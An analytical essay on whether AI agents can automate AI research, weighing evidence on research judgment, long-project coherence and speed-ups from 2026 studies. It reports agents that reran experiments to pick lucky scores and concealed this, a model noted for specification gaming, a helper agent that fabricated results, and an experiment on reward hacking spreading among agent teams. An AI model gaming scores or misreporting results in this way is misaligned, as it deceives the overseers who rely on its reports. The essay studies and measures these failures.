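Companies are already trying to give their models better judgment and coherence, and they may succeed without automated research. Even Erdil expected this eventually. In the 2023 discussion, he predicted that a boring process of engineering would gradually fix the problems, along with better hardware and better ways for models to learn from what they read. Kokotajlo asked why this should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median essentially reflected the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

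Relying on ordinary progress isn't circular, but it changes the forecast. Under the original argument, a date for competent engineers was enough to give a rough date for everything else. If judgment comes from ordinary progress, forecasters also have to predict when judgment will arrive, and it may come later than engineering. Redwood Research's Greenblatt suggests that outside heavily practised domains, taste improves mostly through pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. He estimates that pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times slower than AI overall, though he thought 2026 might be an unusually good year for it.

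Faster engineering could still bring that date forward. The reader who answered Patel argued that agents could solve learning on the job by speeding up the usual research, without a stroke of genius. If the solution is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and in a few years AI can do almost all the coding and is fairly good at analysing experiments, the reader thinks the remaining 5 to 15 years could shrink to 1 to 3. That implies research running about five times faster, which is also what Kokotajlo and Lifland guess for elite scientists with superhuman coders. If research ran only one and a half times faster, ten remaining years would become nearly seven. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but only the larger speed-up supports a forecast of rapid change.

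### Blockers or delays

Kokotajlo himself answered Erdil that ordinary progress would soon shrink the weaknesses, and that until then they "aren't strong blockers", because agents could still do the engineering under human leadership. He took a similar view of agents' failures on strange or hostile inputs, saying that agents could make some errors as long as they noticed and recovered from enough of them for a large community of agents to keep making progress.

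Either half of this answer is enough to avoid circularity. If the agents' deficiencies shrink, agents would be able to take over the research directly, and if the deficiencies last, human scientists could work around them. But for Kokotajlo to be right, either the deficiencies must shrink fairly soon, or scientists who work around them must still get a large speed-up. Both are empirical questions. Test results on judgment and coherence can help answer the first, and measurements inside AI companies can help answer the second.

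Cotra's view fell between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. She expected poor transfer and poor learning from examples to cause many small problems rather than block progress. These problems would arise wherever an agent had to absorb something new and act on it intelligently. Companies could work around each one, for example by having agents reason aloud about what they had learned and store the lessons in an external memory. This would take larger models or more tedious engineering than Kokotajlo allowed for. She gave about a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's scenario or something faster, and about 15% to Erdil's or something slower.

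She also noted that doubts about a four-year forecast are mostly reasons to lengthen it, since a problem that turns out harder than expected can add many years, while an easier one can shorten it by four at most. When somebody asked why the same did not apply to a twenty-year forecast, she replied that it might, but that there were many more examples of big, difficult changes across society happening in twenty years than in four.

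The participants disagreed about how such delays accumulate. Erdil thought forecasters should normally multiply the expected time by some factor, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step, but not when they extend a measured trend. For example, he said, nobody halves the projected growth of solar power to allow for unexpected trouble. This is a fair point about trends, but the move from competent engineers to competent scientists is an imagined step, so by Kokotajlo's own reasoning forecasters should expect delays there.

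The argument is therefore circular only if it claims that agents that cannot yet do research without people will gain the missing skills by doing research without people. An agent on its own would face this problem, because it would have to get research judgment some other way before it could rely on research to fix its other weaknesses. Inside an AI company, the argument is not circular, because people can lead the research until agents are able to. It is still uncertain when agents will acquire research skills, and this can't be inferred from when they become good engineers.

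## Can AI agents make the judgments that research requires?

Human scientists can make these judgments for agents for a while, but agents that do research without people need judgment of their own. People develop it mostly through experience. A new researcher chooses experiments badly, sees the results and slowly learns which kinds are worth running. Most of this learning is specific to one field, so a good chemist who moves into AI has to build up much of it again. It also becomes outdated as a field changes, and AI changes quickly.

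An agent might learn judgment from records of research people have already done, or from the results of a great many new experiments. It might also compensate for weak intuitions by thinking about each choice for much longer than a person could.

### Learning from past research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had done better, using results from published papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It then chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's original training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a coin toss,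 and so did stronger models of the time.

Wen and colleagues also had 25 experts in language processing vote on 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. With so few pairs, luck could explain the difference. More surprisingly, the experts did no better than chance, although they spent only about nine minutes on each answer.

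A small model can also learn to pick the better of two research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. This kind of judgment seems to come more from practice on the right examples than from general ability.

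In both tests, however, researchers had already tried the two ideas and published the results. A research lead has to choose from many more ideas, most of which fail. When Wen and colleagues tested their system on unpublished projects, its accuracy fell to 63.6%.

The invented example of the agent with perfect code and no judgment gives a rough sense of how much this would help. In that example, one in twenty available ideas was good, and the company could run twenty comparisons a week. Suppose the agent had a filter that let through 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the useless ones. The share of good ideas among those that got through would be

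(0.05 × 0.77) / (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 0.23) ≈ 0.15

The agent alone would then find three good ideas a week instead of one, compared with five under the human lead. With a filter that was right 63.6% of the time, it would find fewer than two. These numbers are only illustrative, because accuracy at comparing pairs isn't quite the same as accuracy at filtering. But even a mediocre filter is useful when experiments are expensive.

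Models have done worse at predicting which research other people will build on. In one small experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they would gather citations. All three did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the papers did not help much. The experiment had no human scores for comparison, though, and citations depend on fame and timing as well as on the quality of an idea.

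### Learning from new experiments, or thinking for longer

Published papers leave out most failures. AI companies have logs of their own failed experiments, and they could interview their researchers, but people find it hard to put much of what they know into words. A company can also run new experiments to train AI on. In the exchange *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Greenblatt suggests training AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of small and large experiments, more than any person could practise on. The AI would then use its predictions to decide which experiments to run, skipping those whose results were already clear.

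If a model gives an experiment an even chance of success, the result provides one bit of information. If the model is 95% sure of the outcome, the result provides only about 0.29 bits on average, and the company could usually use its computing power better elsewhere. Choosing experiments this way works only if the model's confidence is justified, because an overconfident model would skip the experiments that could correct it.

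Greenblatt thinks that training very good taste this way might be somewhat tricky but not that hard. The difficulty is probably with large experiments, because a company can easily produce tens of thousands of small results but has few large ones to learn from. Large experiments are also where good judgment saves the most.

There is less evidence that long deliberation can make up for weak intuitions. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning that had led to correct predictions, its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it on the answers alone. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound, because the model that produced it was barely better than chance. Mule and colleagues had more success with a different training method, but their model still did a little worse when it reasoned first (71.35%) than when it answered directly. Deliberation may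 help a model more if it already has decent intuitions.

In the same exchange, Kokotajlo argues that judgment could improve far beyond the human level. He guesses that the very best researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as researchers at the 90th percentile of their profession, but the two groups have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience. He reasons that if such small differences have such large effects, human brains are probably far from the limit, and somewhat different minds could have much better judgment. An automated researcher as good as a top human expert might double its judgment, then use the improvement to double it again in less time, a process he calls the Tastularity.

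The tenfold difference is a guess, and some of the gap between famous scientists and good ones comes from luck, money and the colleagues that early success attracts. The larger problem is that the argument starts with an AI that already has a top expert's judgment, so it doesn't show how agents with poor judgment would reach that level. And if small differences between nearly identical brains can put one researcher behind another by a factor of ten, the much larger differences between a brain and a language model might put the model even further behind.

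### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a test of judgment on a small scale. Anthropic took sessions from January to March in which its researchers had worked with its AI model, Claude, on open-ended problems, such as diagnosing why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to each one, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

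Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. These results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice. A suggestion picked almost at random might often have been better. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only to compare models.

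The test is more informative as a measure of progress. With 129 cases, chance would typically move the difference between two scores by about 6 points, so a rise of 13 points is probably real, but the true rise could easily be about 7 points or about 20. The judge was also a Claude model and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. Still, the test covers real work, and Anthropic is right that much of research consists of such decisions.

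### Inventing a training method

In a full research project, one poor choice can spoil all the later ones. Older tests of AI research ability left out most of these choices by setting a fixed task. RE-Bench gave agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems to solve under time limits. OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, asked agents to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch.

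In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's first and broadest training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It must come up with its own ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Epoch compares the agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper by human researchers that the agent has never seen. Both the agent and the researchers start with the question of how to beat a strong existing method.

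Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, worth thousands of dollars, and cut them off from the internet. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method did, achieving 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task. When Epoch left those tricks out and compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods it had available.

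By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch expected these models to find the task easier because they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it didn't match the paper's result. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the original result.

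Fable 5.1 had an idea that people had already shown to work, but dropped it, so a lack of good ideas cannot be the whole problem. When a method fails in its first few runs, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the settings need changing. Of these, only the bug is clearly an engineering problem. With faster coding, Fable 5.1 would have got its disappointing results sooner but still abandoned the method.

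InnovationEval has so far used only one target paper, and it sets a high standard. Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human projects don't produce one. An agent could fall well short of SDPO and still do no worse than many research teams given the same question and the same chips. The high standard is a weaker excuse for the agents' failures when they had the paper.

### Misleading claims about results

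Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones. Researchers normally repeat an experiment to average out luck, but picking the best run selects for it. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, ten runs of a useless method will show no gain on average, but the best of the ten will typically be about 1.5 points too high.

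The agents' transcripts show that both had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

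Agents can handle chance variation well in other settings. The AI company Prime Intellect ran about 100 attempts by agents to speed up the training of a small model, and gave them a slightly wrong estimate of how much the results vary by chance. In 62 of the attempts, the agents measured the variation themselves, and these attempts tended to get better results. In 42, they also discovered that the same program with the same random starting point gives slightly different results each time, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Some agents used this to compare methods with less compute. Measuring the variation did not necessarily cause the better results, since stronger models may simply have been better at both measuring it and speeding up training. Even so, the agents in InnovationEval probably had the statistical knowledge to report their results fairly.

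A wrong interpretation can do as much damage when the agent isn't trying to impress anyone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Its arithmetic was correct, but it presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up as soon as so many runs ended without an answer.

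A human lead has to check such agents' results, which uses up some of the time the agents save. Without a human lead, the next agent would build on a false result. Repeating every success protects less than it seemed to in the invented example, because an agent can repeat the experiment and report only the most favorable run.

### Two research papers in six days

Princeton's Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor led another test of whole projects, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their team took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the characters that a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it started from. The team gave each question to an agent based on Claude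 Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper got a 2 and the second a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nearly all the collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Their first ideas were also good, and resembled the original authors' first ideas.

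The agents tested those ideas poorly, using small, artificial or hand-picked data, and gave them up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The other tried six approaches to the detection problem and rejected all of them in its first fourteen hours, with more than a hundred left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a handful of failures. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

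The agents had access to AI reviewers, and the one built into their own set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they should have changed the data or started again. The reviewers listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents seemed unable to tell which mattered.

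If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, companies could train agents' judgment by having AI reviewers mark practice projects. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they point out that both papers in the test were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so the test cannot show whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper.

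The study found no significant cheating of the kind seen in InnovationEval. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and the lead agent, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught it each time. The difference from InnovationEval could be due to the different models, those instructions, or the lack of a single score to maximize.

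Two papers make a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred approaches they had used themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software to check that the result did not depend on one model. Sol found better data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the most promising one at a larger size. It made no new contribution either.

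They did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied to the version that Epoch used, they may partly explain Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval, but they would not explain Sol's low score.

### What a proof checker supplies

In the same year, AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A system that can do this probably has some originality or judgment. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, which discusses GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős, argues that training on verified rewards can produce new knowledge much as evolution produces new forms. The model makes varied attempts, and training strengthens whatever leads to success. On this view, the model does more than recombine what people have written.

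This process needs a way to recognise success, and mathematics has an unusually good one in the proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. It usually finishes quickly, its result doesn't depend on luck, and it can identify a step that fails. Thousands of agents can therefore try bad ideas with little waste, and they can build on one another's results without having to trust one another.

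An AI experiment gives much weaker feedback than a proof checker. The result may take days to arrive, and the score varies by chance and can rise because of a bug. Fable 5 could therefore report a lucky run as an improvement, whereas a checker would reject a faulty proof however well the agent described it. Unlike correct proofs, experiments may also need repeating at a larger scale, because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

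Mathematicians have also already made some of the judgments about a famous open problem, by deciding that it matters and stating what would count as a solution. The agents in the six-day test had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did worst at this. A proof checker does not help with that decision, because it cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, or even whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

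Finding a long proof still takes a lot of judgment about which intermediate steps to try. The mathematical results therefore suggest that AI can acquire judgment in a field where it can practise millions of times and have its attempts reliably checked. They are weaker evidence that this judgment carries over to fields without reliable checks.

Some AI research comes close to having such a referee. Anthropic gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and a score to improve. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly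 to models of the size that Anthropic sells, a kind of failure that researchers cannot detect from a score on small models.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI research will be easier to automate than fields such as biology, because agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. This is a good reason to expect fast improvement on problems like Anthropic's. It applies less well to SDPO, where Epoch's agents also had a score but mostly used their experiments to raise it by luck.

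### Low scores and fast improvement

The agents in these tests are already a generation old, and AI has often gone from failing a test to passing it within a year or two. Progress has been very fast on research tasks with a clear score. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude has to make the training code of a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a similar contest to train an image classifier in under two seconds, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on the best existing method, while Fable 5 set a new record, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. As the title indicates, Fable 5 also stood out at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording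 of a task while missing its purpose, so here too the more capable model was not always more honest.

Progress in open-ended judgment is harder to see. *InnovatorBench* found that earlier models, such as Claude 4 and GPT-5, coped with research tasks that were mainly coding, but that the models were impatient and managed their resources badly. Opus 4.8 and Sol behaved in much the same way in the six-day projects. Anthropic's comparison of next steps does show improvement, but only on single decisions.

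Owen and Bye believe that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. But they have published only one round of results, and GPT-6 Astra's higher score cannot be used as a second data point because Astra had already been exposed to the answer. Measuring a trend would require new target papers for each generation of models.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI was bad at first but later learned to do. It also admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose research problems. Both points seem fair. The 2026 results are good evidence that agents could not yet lead an open-ended project, but they do little to show that agents will need decades to learn. The rapid gains on scored tasks don't show how long it will take either, because people had already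 made the choices in those tasks that agents found hardest.

An AI company is in a good position to find out whether agents can make these judgments. It has thousands of records of its own experiments, researchers who can grade an agent's proposals, and enough chips to test the predictions that an agent gets wrong. An agent on its own would have only the published literature and whatever experiments it could pay for. It could learn a useful amount from the literature, as the small model trained by Mule and colleagues did. But it would have few large experiments to learn from, and nobody to tell it when its best result was due to luck.

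## Does AI research need agents that stay coherent for months?

An agent with good judgment would also have to keep its choices consistent throughout a project, and large AI research projects can last months. Suppose that before an eight-week training run, a team decides to keep some test questions out of the training data. In the fifth week, an agent that has lost track of this decision adds a new batch of data containing many of those questions. The final scores are high but worthless, because the model has already seen the answers. With 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the run has cost about $2.7 million. Checking the data against the test questions every week would have limited the loss to a week's work.

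Slow results also make it harder to learn from mistakes. A programmer who breaks a test finds out in seconds, but a research lead may wait two months to learn whether a decision was right. By then, dozens of other decisions have affected the result too.

### Do slow tasks need far more training?

The horizon length hypothesis holds that AI needs much more training to master a task if the feedback comes slowly. In the 2023 discussion that Habryka moderated, the examples were balancing a broom, where feedback takes less than a second, and running a company, where it takes months or years. Cotra's earlier forecasting model used a version of this idea. In simplified form, the computing power for training is

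C = N × s × c

where N is the number of training examples, s is how many seconds of experience each example contains, and c is the computing power the model uses per second of experience. If N stays the same, moving from one-second examples to million-second examples, which last about twelve days, makes training a million times more expensive. Cotra's former belief that companies would need medium or long examples therefore put very capable AI much further away.

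Kokotajlo expected agents to need long tasks only as a "cherry on top" of their training on short ones. For instance, a company might train a model on 100 trillion short predictions and then on at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If each short prediction counts as one second, 100 million long tasks would contain as much experience as all the short predictions, so adding them would only double the total cost.

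Even so, 100 million twelve-day tasks add up to about three million years of experience, and somebody has to find or invent the tasks. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* makes the same point about video games. A company can't train a model to win a billion video games because that many don't exist, and playing each for ten hours would take ten billion hours. Agents can work faster than people and in parallel, but thinking faster doesn't shorten an eight-week training run.

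Cotra had largely accepted Kokotajlo's view by 2023, and progress since then fits it fairly well. Time horizons have grown from seconds to more than a day, and models still learn first by predicting short pieces of text. But an agent can run tests every few minutes during a long programming task, so longer time horizons are weak evidence of how well agents would do on tasks where feedback takes weeks.

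### Dividing a long project among agents

A project can stay on course for years even if nobody works on all of it. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about 100 mathematicians and more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). They divided the work, wrote down their results and relied on one another's. Some information still got lost. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but closing a remaining gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

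AI agents can divide work in a similar way. A coordinating agent splits a project into short tasks, helper agents do them, and all of them keep notes in a shared record. The hierarchy seems to matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting back a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

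The earlier example of a team removing near-copies of web pages from its training data shows what such agents hand over, and what they can lose:

1. The coordinator writes an instruction for each task. The first helper learns that it should build a filter, but not that the team worries about losing computer code from the data.
2. The helper builds the filter and notices that it removes many code files. It decides that this is probably fine and hands over the program with a two-line note. Its doubt disappears along with the rest of its working text.
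3. A second helper trains the two models. Its working text fills up halfway through, so it writes itself a summary and continues from that. The summary leaves out a crash that forced one run to restart.
4. The second helper reports that the filtered model does better on two tests and worse on a coding test. It hands over the scores but not the history of the runs.
5. The coordinator reads both notes and concludes that removing near-copies makes models worse at coding. The real cause was a badly designed filter, but no agent knew about both the missing code and the low score.

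The coordinator could have asked the first helper for more detail, or read its full log if the system had kept one. But a coordinator that read every log would fill up its own working text, so it again has to judge which details might matter later.

Better records can prevent some of these losses. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University researchers that turns published mathematics into computer-checked proofs. It writes down failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them. Agents work on separate tasks in parallel, but they make changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. When something looks doubtful, the system stops and asks a person. Between January and August 2026, it proved four major theorems on the way to the classification of finite simple groups. Its longest single run lasted more than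 nine days, during which it had to condense its working text hundreds of times.

### Three large mathematical projects

The biggest team of agents worked for only a few days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They found the answer in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to produce a computer-checked version. If every agent worked the whole time, together they did about 100 years of work, but none had to keep going for more than four days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

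OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that a research lead would make. They chose the problems and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. They also set easier problems, including one about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in around 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. Later they had an AI tool collect the best ideas from each group and passed these on to the agents. Without that step, a good idea might have stayed within the group that had it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while producing about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write), or only one message for every 48,000 tokens.

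The central method was part of the long-range plan, so its origin matters too. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it.

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it follows from, so any agent could look up what still needed proving and start there. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which tasks to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.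 The overall plan came from a published proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to do the same job by hand, said we learned nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, an ordinary database in place of Prove2Me and no researcher giving directions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers and the team finished in 28.7 hours. The agents organised themselves well, but people had already done much of the planning by supplying the final theorem, 59 milestones, the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results proved in the first project. The lead agent had to stay coherent for little more than a day, and the software sent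 it 19 reminders of how much time remained.

Axiom's computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups was the longest of the three projects, at 24 days. Staff directed dozens of agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and reports that staff started the agents off with a blueprint of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof. The most serious was a false step in one theorem, which meant the plan itself was wrong, and Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with two specialists in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to get around it.

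### How much a proof checker helps

Once a proof checker has accepted a result, agents can rely on it without remembering how they reached it. This matters most when a project has many steps. The longest chain of results in FormaTheoria has 458 levels, each depending on the one before. If each level had a 99% chance of being correct, the whole chain would have only about a 1% chance of being correct (0.99⁴⁵⁸). With a checker verifying each result, agents can make the chain as long as necessary.

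Findings in AI research stay uncertain, so the risk of error grows with each finding a team builds on. An agent using the latest finding needs to know how strong the evidence was for the earlier ones, which short notes tend to leave out.

But the checker didn't keep the agents working towards the same goal. In the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could already check their proofs but still lost track of the project. They needed a good list of what remained to be done. Mathematicians can often split a theorem into such a list in advance, whereas the next task in AI research usually depends on the result of the last one.

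Teams of agents also do better when they can measure their progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that shared their discoveries did as well on a set of unfamiliar games as four times as many agents working separately. Four communicating agents also produced an image classifier that was smaller than the best human version. However, the researchers warn that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

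An experiment in Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) shows how a team can go wrong without one. Fifty agents spent three hours in the building game Minecraft trying to create a thriving civilisation. They cut down nearly every tree within reach in 90 seconds, then crowded into shelters, rationed food and set up a bureaucracy with permits and written rules. The agents coordinated a great deal but achieved little, though this was a single run of a game.

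Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing experiments with fast results. In AutoResearch, an agent changes a training program, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. *The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that agents are good at this kind of search but lack "long-horizon evidential discipline". People still have to decide what to optimise, what counts as evidence and when a result is strong enough to believe. Five-minute experiments also can't reveal an effect that appears only after weeks of training.

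### Bad habits in the shared record

A shared record can spread mistakes as well as useful results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told them not to write code just to get past a test. They could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

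When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the record had not labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the record had accepted the cheat, 82% did. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

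Losing information had one benefit. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Short-lived agents may therefore forget bad habits as well as good reasons for decisions.

Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming tasks that agents could not pass honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the behaviour is not inevitable. But AI research offers many opportunities for it. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval repeated training runs until they got a lucky score. If an automatic check accepted such a score, other agents could learn the false result and the trick behind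 it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which is easier to do for code than for research conclusions.

### Is a year harder than a month?

Agents that could manage a project for a month might soon be able to manage one for much longer. Jurkovic, who worked on the AI 2027 timelines forecast with Lifland, argues in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) that staying coherent for a month, for a year and for ten years, at least in the way people do it, are "extremely similar skills". AI might therefore learn them in quick succession, though Jurkovic gives this only some probability.

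The idea is worth taking seriously because nobody keeps a whole year of work in mind. People remember the goal, look things up and review the plan from time to time, and someone who can do this for a month may only need to keep doing it. A post on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that people don't seem to have planning horizons in the sense that AI does. One reader agreed but suggested a practical limit of about five years, pointing to the horizons that many institutions choose.

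Longer projects can also cause problems that shorter ones don't. An agent on a one-month project may never see the consequences of its early decisions, so it gets no practice at tracing a failure in November back to a choice in February. Over a year, AI researchers get new tools and read about rival methods, so an agent has to know when to abandon its plan as well as how to follow it. Many students who do well on month-long assignments struggle with a doctoral thesis. Some run out of money or enthusiasm, which may not affect an agent, but others never learn to choose the next step for themselves.

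The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem partly support this objection, because the agents did well early on but failed as the project grew. Better record-keeping then fixed the problem within the same project, without a breakthrough in training. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how companies organise agents, which they can improve quickly.

Even if Jurkovic is right, coherence would not be enough. He thinks that agents able to complete year-long tasks half the time would very likely still be unable to automate AI research. His reasoning is also hard to test directly, because companies would release several better models before an agent finished a year-long trial.

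## How fast would progress be if AI did part or all of the research?

Agents that cannot lead a project may still do most of the work on it. Suppose agents take over 80% of the work in an AI company's research and do it ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 20 days of human work and 8 days of agents' work, or 28 days in total, so research would run about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents' work took no time, the project would still take 20 days.

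This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that agents do and s is how many times faster they do it. With p = 0.8 and s = 10 the speed-up is 3.6, and whatever the value of s, it never exceeds 5.

### A bet against Amdahl's law?

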